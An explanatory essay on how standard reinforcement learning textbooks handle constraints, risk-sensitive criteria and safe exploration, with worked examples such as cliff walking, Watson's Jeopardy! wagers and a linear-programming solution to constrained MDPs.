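# How standard reinforcement learning textbooks treat constraints, risk and safety

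## What do constraint, risk and safe exploration mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The task is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Operations researchers and control engineers work on the same mathematical problem, but they more often know in advance how the system behaves and use that knowledge to compute a plan.

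In the standard formulation of reinforcement learning, the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible on average. People who use it to run a machine or a business often want something besides a good average. Constraints cap some form of damage, risk-sensitive criteria guard against rare disasters, and safe exploration keeps the agent from breaking things while it is still learning. All three are called "safety", but a method that handles one can fail completely at another.

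### The standard problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, build up the notation on pages 48 to 58 of their second edition. The essentials fit in five lines:

- MDP: $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$.
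- Policy: $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- Return: $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, the sum of rewards along one run, where the discount rate $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) shrinks the later ones.
- Value function: $v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$, the average return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$.
- Standard objective: $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0]$, the policy with the highest expected return.

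The return is a random quantity. The same policy, started in the same state, will do well on some runs and badly on others, and the expectation keeps only the mean of all this. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the standard objective risk-neutral for that reason, since it neglects the variance and everything else about the distribution. (Their survey defines "return" as the expected sum. Sutton and Barto's usage, the sum along one run, is the one that lets a return have a spread.)

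Much of the appeal of the expectation is computational. The value of a state equals the average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever state comes next:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

The Bellman equation breaks a problem about the whole future into many problems about one step. Nearly everything in the standard books builds on dynamic programming, the family of methods that use this equation. Szepesvári (2010), in *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, treats only the expected discounted total reward and explains on page x that this criterion is widely used and the easiest to handle mathematically. Sutton and Barto also offer a more philosophical justification, the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal.

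### Constraints: a limit on an average

A made-up example of a delivery robot shows what each departure from the standard objective changes. The robot carries parcels across a building by one of two routes, and each trip counts as one run. The first route, a corridor, earns 8 points a trip, but on half the trips the robot scrapes a wall, which does 1 point of damage. The second route passes the top of a staircase and earns 10 points a trip, but on one trip in a thousand the robot falls, which does 900 points of damage.

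A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps damage of this kind apart from the reward, as a second signal $c$ with its own limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the definition in this form and credits it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows for several costs, each with its own limit. Altman's publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high, which is a rather different kind of application from a robot near a staircase. An average limit on delay makes sense in a communication network because one late packet does little harm.

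Two routes to a solution recur in the literature. One works with state-action frequencies, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. The other attaches a price $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of cost and looks for the price at which the limit holds:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Suppose the robot's limit is an average of 1 point of damage per trip. The corridor averages 0.5 and the stair route 0.9, so both comply, and the optimal policy for the CMDP takes the stair route because it earns more reward. This policy satisfies the constraint as written, but the robot still falls about once in a thousand trips. Tightening the limit to 0.6 makes falls rarer but doesn't prevent them. The best policy then chooses between the routes at random, taking the stair route on a quarter of trips, and the robot falls about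 once in four thousand trips.

This follows from the definition, not from a defect in any particular algorithm. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a process with a maximum temperature, where the CMDP keeps the expected constraint cost below a threshold over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations. A designer who wants no falls at all can instead use an action constraint, which removes the stair route from the robot's choices. This rule holds on every trip, but the designer must know beforehand which action to remove.

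### Risk: the shape of the return

Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent maximises, so that the spread or the bad tail of the return counts as well as its mean. Three of them come up constantly:

- Mean minus variance: $\mathbb{E}[G] - k\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, with $k > 0$ setting the degree of caution.
- Exponential utility: $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}]$, which is cautious when $\beta < 0$.
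- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR): $\frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha q_u \, du$, where $q_u$ is the return that a run falls below with probability $u$. In words, it is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

The sign of $\beta$ is easy to misread because conventions differ. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth and Fu (2018) write the exponential criterion for costs to minimise, where a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion. García and Fernández use both conventions: their general definition associates positive $\beta$ with risk aversion, but their expansion of the formula for rewards associates it with risk-seeking.

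To apply these to the robot, subtract the damage from the points earned and treat the result as the return.

| Criterion | Corridor | Stair route | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 7.5 | 9.1 | Stair route |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 7.5 | 1.0 | Corridor |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.01 | 7.5 | −211 | Corridor |
| CVaR, worst 1% of trips | 7 | −80 | Corridor |
| CVaR, worst 50% of trips | 7 | 8.2 | Stair route |

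The last two rows both use CVaR but give different results. When the calculation averages over half of all trips, the falls again have little effect on the average. Adopting CVaR therefore does not determine how careful the robot will be, because somebody still has to choose the fraction.

For small $\beta$ the exponential criterion is close to $\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)$, so García and Fernández group the exponential methods with those that identify risk with variance. On the stair route, that approximation gives about 5, while the exact figure is −211, because the loss from a fall is so large that the terms beyond the variance dominate. García and Fernández object that variance can understate rare and severe events and penalises unexpectedly high returns as heavily as unexpectedly low ones. These objections are sound for variance but do not fully apply to the exponential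 criterion.

The survey also covers the worst-case criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely. In an example it takes from Matthias Heger, one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst outcome of $44 + 2\gamma$, while for the other both are $310 + 2\gamma$. Choosing the second policy gives up one point of expected return to raise the worst outcome by 266 points. That trade looks easy to accept, but such trades are harder to accept in general, because the criterion gives just as much weight to a disaster with a probability of one in a billion. García and Fernández cite an experiment by Chris Gaskett in which a worst-case learner in a grid world with a cliff became so pessimistic that the method could do more harm than good.

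Risk measures and constraints are easy to combine. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that a risk-constrained problem can replace the expected cost in a CMDP with CVaR. For the robot, this would mean limiting the average damage over the worst 1% of trips, which is 1 point in the corridor and 90 on the stair route. A limit of 1 would exclude the stair route, which the limit on the average over all trips did not do.

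Risk measures are less mathematically convenient than expected costs. In a CMDP with expected costs, reward and cost are both expected sums, and each has an ordinary Bellman equation. Prashanth and Fu report that the variance of a discounted return also has a Bellman equation, but its operator need not be monotone. Roughly, this means that improving the later part of a policy is no longer guaranteed to improve the whole, and policy iteration (a basic dynamic programming method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it) depends on that guarantee. They also cite a proof that finding the best trade-off between mean and variance is NP-hard even when the agent knows the model completely, which means that no one has found, or expects to find, an algorithm that stays fast as problems grow. CVaR, by contrast, is convex, which suits it to standard optimisation techniques.

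### Safe exploration: harm done while learning

All the criteria so far apply to a finished policy. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the harm done during learning acceptably low, and we can't judge this from how good the final policy is.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to learn from experience to take the corridor, because that route has the better 1% CVaR. The robot uses the common ε-greedy rule: it takes the route that currently looks best, except that with probability ε it picks a route at random. If ε is 0.1 and the corridor already looks best, the robot still goes past the stairs on 5% of its trips. Over 100,000 training trips, that makes 5,000 passes, about five falls and about 4,500 points of damage. The designer then switches exploration off. The finished policy never goes near the stairs, and it does better on three of the table's five rows, including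 1% CVaR.

Training can also be safe when the resulting policy is not. A robot trained entirely in a simulator harms nothing while it learns, but it may learn a policy that takes the stairs every time.

Exploring less does not remove the difficulty, because rare harms often don't appear in small samples. A robot that has passed the staircase 500 times has about a 61% chance of never having fallen, and in that case the stair route will look simply better in its records. García and Fernández make the general point that random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before the agent can label it undesirable, so an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid all such states without some outside knowledge. The argument is strongest where the agent cannot predict the dangerous states from the safe ones.

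### The usual map of the field

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. They divide the methods into two groups. The first changes the objective, using worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained criteria, or one of a few measures from finance. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, either by drawing on outside knowledge (a sensible starting policy, recorded demonstrations or a teacher who steps in) or by using a risk measure to guide which actions the agent tries.

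Their running example for the second branch is a model helicopter, which may crash constantly under ε-greedy exploration. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 competition started with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, so it did not have to learn to fly by crashing.

The survey acknowledges that the branches overlap, since changing the objective also changes how the agent explores. The constrained group is also broader than Altman's CMDP. It includes work by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel that restricts the agent to states from which it can return to its starting point with a chosen probability. This restriction applies to exploration as much as to the final policy.

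### The authors and their books

Sutton and Barto published their introduction to reinforcement learning in 1998 and a much larger second edition in 2018. They write for readers in all the related disciplines, avoid a rigorous formal treatment, and intend the book as the main text for a one- or two-semester course. Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) is a graduate-level book on the theory, written from the perspective of operations research. His more accessible textbook with Chan, *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is for undergraduates, graduate students and people studying on their own.

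Dimitri Bertsekas has written several overlapping books. *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) covers decision problems too large to solve exactly. It is for readers with a background in either artificial intelligence or control, and requires calculus, elementary probability and a little matrix algebra. His course at Arizona State University now uses *A Course in Reinforcement Learning*, whose second edition dates from 2025. Szepesvári's short 2010 book gives a quick overview of the algorithms for advanced undergraduates, graduate students, researchers and practitioners.

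These authors can be called standard largely because they refer readers to one another's books and other researchers cite them. Sutton and Barto's preface (page xiv) recommends Szepesvári's book and the 1996 book by Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis as supplements. Szepesvári directs readers to Sutton and Barto and to Bertsekas on page x, and to Puterman on page 1. García and Fernández, writing about safety, cite Sutton and Barto for reinforcement learning and Puterman for the MDP. These references are not fully independent, since Szepesvári thanks both Bertsekas and Sutton for reading his manuscript. They are better evidence of the books' standing among researchers than of how many courses assign them.

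## What does Sutton and Barto's textbook say about safety?

Sutton and Barto's second edition has 480 pages before its references. The index lists four of them under safety (434 and 476 to 478) and has no entries for constraint, risk, regret or Lagrange multiplier. Two passages that the index doesn't list under safety matter at least as much. One is an example on page 132 in which the agent has to get past a cliff, and the other is an account on page 430 of how IBM's quiz-playing computer kept its bets under control. All of this material except the cliff example is in the last two chapters, on applications and open problems.

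### Cliff walking

Example 6.6 is in the chapter on temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that revise their value estimates after every step. The agent must cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, both in the bottom row with a cliff between them. Each step earns a reward of −1, so shorter routes are better. Stepping into the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the run ends when the agent reaches the goal.

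Sutton and Barto use the example to compare two algorithms, in nearly the same words in 1998 and 2018. Sarsa and Q-learning both keep a table of action values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Both explore with the ε-greedy rule, with ε set to 0.1. Their updates differ in one term:

- Sarsa: $Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma\,Q(S',A') - Q(S,A)]$
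- Q-learning: $Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)]$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S'$ is the next state and $A'$ is the action the agent takes there. Sarsa is on-policy, which means it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves. Q-learning is off-policy and estimates the value of the best policy, whatever policy the agent is following.

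An agent trained with Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff, and occasionally falls off because of a random move. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid, which Sutton and Barto call "safer". It also collects more reward per run during training, although Q-learning learns the values of the optimal policy.

How dangerous is the edge? The ε-greedy rule picks at random among four moves on 10% of steps, so the agent steps down by accident with a probability of 0.025. On the usual 4 × 12 version of the grid, ten squares along the edge route lie directly above the cliff. The chance of a fall on one pass is therefore

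$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22$$

A fall doesn't end the run, so the agent may fall several times before it reaches the goal. The average is about 0.29 falls per completed run, which costs 29 points. Walking one row further up takes only two more steps, and a fall from there requires two downward slips close together, which happens on about 0.6% of passes. (The start square also borders the cliff, but that affects every route.)

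Sarsa learns this difference from experience. About one time in forty, the next action $A'$ in an edge square is the step down, whose value is roughly −100 plus the negative return from starting again. Those samples lower the estimated value of entering each edge square by about 2.5 points, and the reductions add up along the row. Q-learning uses the maximum value over the next actions, so the value of the step down never affects its estimate for the previous square.

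All the randomness here comes from the agent. The grid itself is deterministic, as Sutton and Barto point out on page 134. The detour is a response to the agent's own exploration, and it stops being worthwhile when exploration becomes rare enough:

| Exploration rate ε | Falls per 100 runs on the edge route | Average return, edge route | Average return, one row up | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
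| 0.1 | 29 | −41.8 | −15.6 | One row up |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | −15.5 | −15.0 | One row up |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | −13.3 | −15.0 | Edge |

These figures ignore steps wasted on harmless random moves and on repeating the route after a fall. The two routes do equally well when ε is about 0.008, where the expected loss from falls, $10 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{4} \times 100$, equals the longer route's two extra steps. Sutton and Barto note that if ε were gradually reduced, both methods would converge to the optimal policy, which is the walk along the edge.

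The edge in this grid is harmless once exploration stops, but an edge in a physical setting might not be. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the agent down with probability 0.001 in each edge square. This lowers the average return by about 1 point per run, less than the two-step detour would, so both methods would still settle on the edge as ε went to zero, and the agent would fall about once in a hundred runs. Sarsa with ε at 0.1 would keep away from this edge too, but only because exploration happens to move the agent down 25 times as often as the wind does. A designer who wants a margin against wind should base it on the wind, because ε is a poor way to set it.

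The example is therefore useful for showing how exploration can reduce reward, but misleading as a lesson about caution in general. Both algorithms maximise an expected sum, without limiting the number of falls or penalising variability in the return, and both learn to avoid the cliff by falling into it. Sutton and Barto plot the sum of rewards in each run, which combines falls and step counts in one number. They use the same measure when they return to the cliff on page 133 to test Expected Sarsa (a variant that averages over the possible next actions instead of sampling one). The two exercises after the example cover why Q-learning counts as off-policy and whether it becomes identical to Sarsa when the agent always picks the greedy action. A teacher could add a third on the number of falls.

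### Watson's wagers

The book's only worked application of risk aversion is a game. Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, beat human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A few squares on the show's board hide a "Daily Double", and a contestant who picks one must bet part of their score before seeing the clue. IBM's researchers used reinforcement learning to set the size of Watson's bets, and Sutton and Barto describe the method on pages 429 to 431. For each possible bet, Watson computed

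$$\hat q(s, \text{bet}) = p\,\hat v(S_W + \text{bet}, \dots) + (1-p)\,\hat v(S_W - \text{bet}, \dots)$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance of a right answer, $S_W$ is Watson's score and $\hat v$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that Watson goes on to win. The researchers trained the network on millions of simulated games against models of human players.

Always taking the bet with the highest $\hat q$ led to what Watson's researchers called "a frightening amount of risk". To reduce it, they subtracted from each bet's $\hat q$ a small fraction of the standard deviation of $\hat v$ across the right and wrong outcomes. They also ruled out any bet that would leave $\hat v$ too low after a wrong answer.

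An invented case shows both at work. Watson has a 0.7 chance of answering correctly and can bet big or small.

| | Big bet | Small bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning after a right answer | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Chance of winning after a wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| Standard deviation | 0.275 | 0.105 |
| Mean minus a tenth of the deviation | 0.693 | 0.700 |

Watson would make the big bet if it considered only the mean chance of winning. Subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation from each bet's mean reverses the choice, as would subtracting any fraction above about 5%. A rule requiring the chance of winning after a wrong answer to stay above 0.4 would exclude the big bet regardless of its mean.

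Sutton and Barto give the formula for $\hat q$ but describe the two adjustments only in words. They say, without figures, that the adjustments slightly reduced Watson's expected chance of winning and greatly reduced the downside risk. Tesauro and colleagues (2014), who designed the strategy, report the figures in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*. The average risk of a single Daily Double bet fell from 16.4% to 11.3%, and the expected chance of winning a game fell by 0.3%. In one practice game, Watson had 11,000 dollars and each opponent had 4,200. The adjustments reduced Watson's bet from the risk-neutral amount of about 9,300 dollars to 6,700. This lowered its chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4% and cut the potential damage from a wrong answer by more than ten percentage points.

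This use of risk aversion is odd, because Watson's goal was to win and $\hat v$ already measures the probability of winning. If the estimates in the table are right, a player wins 72.0% of games with the big bet and 71.1% with the small one, so choosing the small bet out of caution loses more games. The spread between the two outcomes has no further effect on the chance of winning, and a player who cares only about winning should ignore it.

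The explanation is that the estimates may be wrong. Tesauro and colleagues list three possible sources of error: the network's approximations, the simulated opponents and the limited data behind the estimate of $p$. Big bets are more exposed to these errors. In the invented case, the small bet is better if the true chance of a right answer is below about 0.68 instead of the estimated 0.70. They also found that the limit on losses sometimes increased Watson's expected chance of winning, because the network systematically bet too much in certain positions near the end of a game. Sutton and Barto leave this reason out and explain the danger only by the size of the possible loss. The omission is unfortunate because possible errors in value estimates are a reason for caution with nearly every method in the book.

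Sutton and Barto also describe the limit on losses slightly differently from the original. In their account, Watson could not make a bet that would take its chance of winning below a certain level if it answered wrongly. In the original, the limit applied to how much lower that chance would be after losing the bet than after losing the minimum bet. When Watson is already far behind, a fixed floor might rule out every bet, whereas a limit on the drop always allows the minimum bet.

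How much caution is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of winning, and Watson's caution lowered it only slightly. Human players are far too cautious. Tesauro and colleagues examined more than 2,200 past games and estimated that contestants lowered their chance of winning by 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points on the last Daily Double, mainly by betting too little. Players in the lead bet $2,590 on average, while the recommended average was $5,380.

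The method would be hard to apply to most reinforcement learning problems. Watson made only one or two such bets in a game, each with two outcomes, and the deviation covered only the step from the bet to the answer. Everything after that was averaged into $\hat v$. Using a one-step deviation avoids the awkward mathematics of the variance of a whole return, which Prashanth and Fu describe, but it works badly when risk builds up over many small steps, because the standard deviations of independent quantities do not add. Over 100 independent and equally uncertain steps, the sum of the one-step deviations is ten times the deviation of the total.

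### The memory controller and other applications

Page 434, the first page listed under safety in the book's index, is about computer memory. A memory controller schedules requests to read and write data. It must open a row of memory cells before reading from it and close that row before opening another, and each command must follow strict timing rules. In 2008 Engin İpek and colleagues designed a controller that uses reinforcement learning to learn this scheduling while the computer is running.

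The controller uses Sarsa and explores with ε set to 0.05. Its reward is 1 for every read or write command and 0 for anything else, which encourages it to move as much data as possible. The simulated chip ran at 4 gigahertz with ten processor cycles to each memory cycle, so a controller that issues a command on every memory cycle makes 400 million choices a second, up to 20 million of them exploratory. At that rate, it would break any timing rule it was free to break many times before it could learn from a penalty.

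İpek and colleagues did not give it that freedom. In the notation of Chapter 3 of the book, the agent chooses from a set $\mathcal{A}(s)$ of actions available in state $s$, and the designers in effect fixed these sets in advance so that they contained only legal commands. The ε-greedy policy then becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}(s)| & \text{for the best-looking action in } \mathcal{A}(s) \\ \varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}(s)| & \text{for every other action in } \mathcal{A}(s) \\ 0 & \text{for every action outside } \mathcal{A}(s) \end{cases}$$

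The rule applies to random actions as well as deliberate ones. Sutton and Barto conclude on page 434 that exploration could not endanger the hardware and that learning stayed within a "safe" region of a much larger state space.

The book's best treatment of a constraint is to limit which actions the agent can take. This changes nothing in the theory, because an MDP with fewer actions is still an MDP and the same algorithms apply. Removing "down" from the ten squares above the cliff and "right" from the start square would also solve the cliff problem, because the agent could explore freely without falling. Avoiding the edge would then have little benefit for Sarsa.

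Sutton and Barto also note that the rules and the learning used different information. The controller learned from six numbers describing the queue of requests, while the sets of legal commands depended on many other features of the hardware. The agent therefore never needed to represent, or even observe, why a command was illegal. Watson's limit on losses, by contrast, relied on the same learned network that it was meant to correct.

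However, the approach has two demanding conditions. Someone must know the rules in advance, and here they came from the memory chip's specification. Every state must also have at least one safe action. When no other command was legal, the controller issued one that does nothing, but a helicopter in flight has no equivalent. For systems like that, the designer must also exclude actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to states with no safe way out. The book does not discuss such actions, and identifying them can be as hard as solving the original problem.

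In simulation, the learning controller ran nine demanding programs 7% to 33% faster than the best conventional design, averaging 19%. A version that kept learning did 8% better than one with fixed values, which gives some reason to accept exploration on a working machine. Nobody built the chip, because fabrication would have cost too much, so only reasoning about the design supports the claim that learning would be safe on real hardware.

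In the 1998 edition, Sutton and Barto described two other systems with restricted actions that are not among the second edition's case studies. Crites and Barto trained a program to direct four elevators in a simulated building. An elevator could not pass a floor where one of its passengers wanted to get out, or reverse while it still had passengers travelling in its current direction. Several of the elevator rules were meant to give the program some prior knowledge and make the problem easier to learn. Singh and Bertsekas trained another program to assign radio channels to mobile phone calls. To prevent interference, it could use a channel only if no nearby call was already on it.

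The elevator study also built mild risk aversion into its reward. Crites and Barto minimised the average squared waiting time, so one passenger who waits two minutes counts as much as four who wait one minute each. Engineers also track the share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds. A CMDP could limit that share directly, but Crites and Barto only reported it afterwards.

On pages 450 to 453 of the second edition, in a passage the index does not list under safety, Sutton and Barto describe work at Adobe by Georgios Theocharous, Philip Thomas and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, who trained policies for choosing which advertisement to show to a returning visitor. Because a new policy might do worse than the one already running, the researchers used records collected under other policies to estimate how the new one would perform and to guarantee, with high probability, that it would be an improvement.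 One of their two data sets contained 4 million interactions with a bank's customers. Sutton and Barto say that they omit the details of this evaluation and explain only how the policies were trained.

### The closing chapter

Near the end of the 1998 edition, Sutton and Barto listed the frontiers of the field: states the agent cannot fully observe, hierarchies of skills, ways to exploit the structure of a task, and teaching by advice or demonstration. The list did not include safety, risk or constraints. In the 2018 edition, they listed six open issues (pages 472 to 475), the last of which is how to make it "acceptably safe" to put learning agents into physical environments. They call this one of the most pressing areas for future research.

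Section 17.4, on pages 469 to 472, prepares the ground with a discussion of reward signals. Sutton and Barto warn that agents can find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them undesirable or even dangerous. They also warn against well-meant extra rewards for reaching subgoals, since an agent may collect these and never achieve the overall goal. They recommend leaving the reward alone and giving the agent a better first guess at the value function:

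$$\hat v(s, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

Here $v_0$ is the designer's guess, $\mathbf{x}(s)$ is a list of features of the state, and the agent learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$. This is the only numbered equation between the start of Section 17.4 and the end of the book's main text, and it is meant to speed up learning.

Sutton and Barto say that, in practice, designers often find a reward signal by trial and error, adjusting the reward and trying again if the agent learns the wrong thing. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. On a real machine, every failed attempt has other consequences, and the section does not discuss how serious they might be.

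The same section covers demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an expert's reward signal from their behaviour. García and Fernández count demonstrations among the tools of safe exploration, but Sutton and Barto present them as a way to help a designer who doesn't know what the rewards should be. A student who read only the textbook would have little reason to connect these techniques with safety.

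Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto, and later Jonathan Sorg and colleagues, found in experiments that an agent with limited time or computing power can come closer to what its designer wants if its reward signal differs from the designer's own measure of success. Sutton and Barto compare this to evolution, which gave animals a taste for certain foods because they cannot perceive nutritional value directly. Reward may therefore match the designer's purpose less closely than the reward hypothesis of Section 3.2 might suggest. A large negative reward may accurately measure how bad an event is, or the designer may have chosen it only because it made training work.

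Section 17.6 then discusses safety at length. Simulators let an agent explore without doing real damage, and most applications at the time learned in simulation. But simulators are often not accurate enough, especially where people are involved, as in education or health care. Sutton and Barto believe that reinforcement learning can reach its full potential only if agents learn in the real world, and they see two difficulties with that.

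One concern is again the reward signal. Sutton and Barto retell Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. They also cite Norbert Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which wishes come true in terrible ways. They add that good reward design is essential when no human can check the agent's actions or easily interrupt it. Only one sentence, on page 477, covers remedies for unwanted results of optimisation. It mentions hard and soft constraints, robust and risk-sensitive policies, and multiple objectives. (A hard constraint rules out solutions that violate it, while a soft one penalises them.) Sutton and Barto then say that researchers have adapted some of these approaches to reinforcement learning and that more work is needed.

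The book contains nothing more about constrained and risk-sensitive methods as a class. It does not define a CMDP or a risk measure, and it has no algorithms, exercises or references for these methods. Section 17.6 cites only a lecture by Herbert Simon, Goethe's poem, Wiener's book and a book by Nick Bostrom, and the bibliographical notes at the end of the chapter stop at Section 17.5. Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs is not in the reference list. An introduction need not teach every specialist method, but a reader persuaded by this sentence has no reference to follow up. Sutton and Barto could have cited García and Fernández's survey, published three years earlier, in one line.

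The other difficulty is harm during learning. Sutton and Barto ask how an agent can get enough experience to perform well without damaging itself or anything around it. They add that a more realistic aim is to keep the probability of such harm acceptably low. This is a clear statement of the safe exploration problem, and the qualification is sensible. But the algorithms in the earlier chapters don't represent the probability of harm. A student could estimate it in the cliff example by counting falls, but would then have to invent a way for the agent to use the estimate.

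Sutton and Barto look to control engineering for guidance on safety. Engineers who automate aircraft or delicate chemical processes have always had to deal with controllers that could cause a catastrophe. They model the system carefully, validate the model and test extensively. They also have a well-developed theory of adaptive controllers that remain stable even when the engineer does not fully know how the system behaves. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that the theory's guarantees depend on assumptions, but consider those guarantees indispensable in practice. They conclude that the hazards of reinforcement learning are not completely different from those engineers have already managed, and that developers are obliged to follow and extend the best practices of related technologies.

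This is good advice, but it does not fit well with the methods the book teaches. The engineering practice it recommends starts with a model of the system. Sarsa and Q-learning do not need one, which is a large part of their appeal, and Sutton and Barto say on page 473 that agents rarely learn a model from data and then plan with it. To apply the control engineers' methods to a cliff-walking robot, students would first have to find out how the robot moves and how far that knowledge could be wrong, neither of which the update rules in Chapter 6 require.

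## How does Puterman's textbook solve a decision problem with constraints?

Unlike Sutton and Barto, Puterman teaches a method for constraints, but it is for readers who already have a full model of the transition probabilities and rewards. Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (2005), an unabridged paperback of the 1994 book, covers constraints in Section 8.9 (pages 398 to 411), in the chapter on average reward. According to the contents pages, the section has six pages on state-action frequencies, four on models with constraints (from page 404) and four on variance criteria. It takes up about 2% of the pages before the index.

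Action constraints, such as the memory controller's timing rules, don't need any of this. Gong's (2024) lecture notes *ISyE 6664*, which follow Puterman's chapters, give the example of a warehouse with room for $M$ units, where a manager with $s$ units in stock may order at most $M - s$. (The "action elimination" in Puterman's Section 6.7 is a different technique, which saves computation by discarding actions that cannot be optimal.) Section 8.9 is for limits on averages, such as a cap on the share of time a machine spends under repair.

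The mathematics here follows Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2012), which sets out the equations for such problems in full. Puterman's section covers the same material as a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook, the book in Kallenberg's title.

### From a policy to a linear program

With dynamic programming, the agent can choose the best action in each state separately, but a limit on average cost makes these choices depend on one another. Whether a machine can run fast in one state without exceeding the limit depends on how much cost it incurs in all the others. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, knew of no technique except linear programming that could solve such problems, though Beutler and Ross use a Lagrange multiplier when there is a single constraint.

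Linear programming finds the largest value of a weighted sum of variables that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The probabilities in a policy are unsuitable variables, because average reward is not linear in them: a change of action in one state also changes how often the process reaches the others. The method therefore describes a policy by its long-run frequencies:

$$x(s,a) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

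This is the share of time the process spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Only some lists of numbers can be the frequencies of a policy. They must satisfy

$$\sum_a x(j,a) = \sum_{s,a} p(j \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \ \text{ for every state } j, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

The equation for state $j$ requires flow balance, meaning the process enters state $j$ as often as it leaves. The normalisation condition makes the shares add up to 1.

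Average reward and average cost are now both linear. If the machine spends 30% of its time on an action that earns 10, this action contributes 3 to the average, whatever happens in the rest of the time. The constrained problem becomes

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\, x(s,a) \le d$$

together with the conditions above. Any standard solver can handle it, and further constraints take one line each. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) points readers to Section 8.8 of Puterman's book for the version without the cost constraint. To turn the answer back into a policy, divide each frequency by the total for its state:

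$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}$$

In a state whose total is zero, Kallenberg's algorithm allows any action, because the process spends no share of its long-run time there.

The smallest example is a machine with one state and two speeds. Running fast earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, while running slowly earns 4 at a cost of 0. The average cost may not exceed 0.25. With one state, flow balance holds automatically, so the program is to maximise $10\,x(\text{fast}) + 4\,x(\text{slow})$ with $x(\text{fast}) + x(\text{slow}) = 1$ and $x(\text{fast}) \le 0.25$. The solution runs the machine fast a quarter of the time, for an average reward of $2.5 + 3 = 5.5$. Always running fast would break the limit, and always running slowly would earn only 4.

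The solver also reports how much the average reward would change if the limit changed. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 would add 0.06 to the average reward, a rate of 6 per unit. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier (using it as a penalty in the reward is a different method). The 2025 paper *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* attributes to Puterman two reasons for preferring linear programming to value or policy iteration, which are that constraints fit naturally into the model and that it allows this kind of sensitivity analysis.

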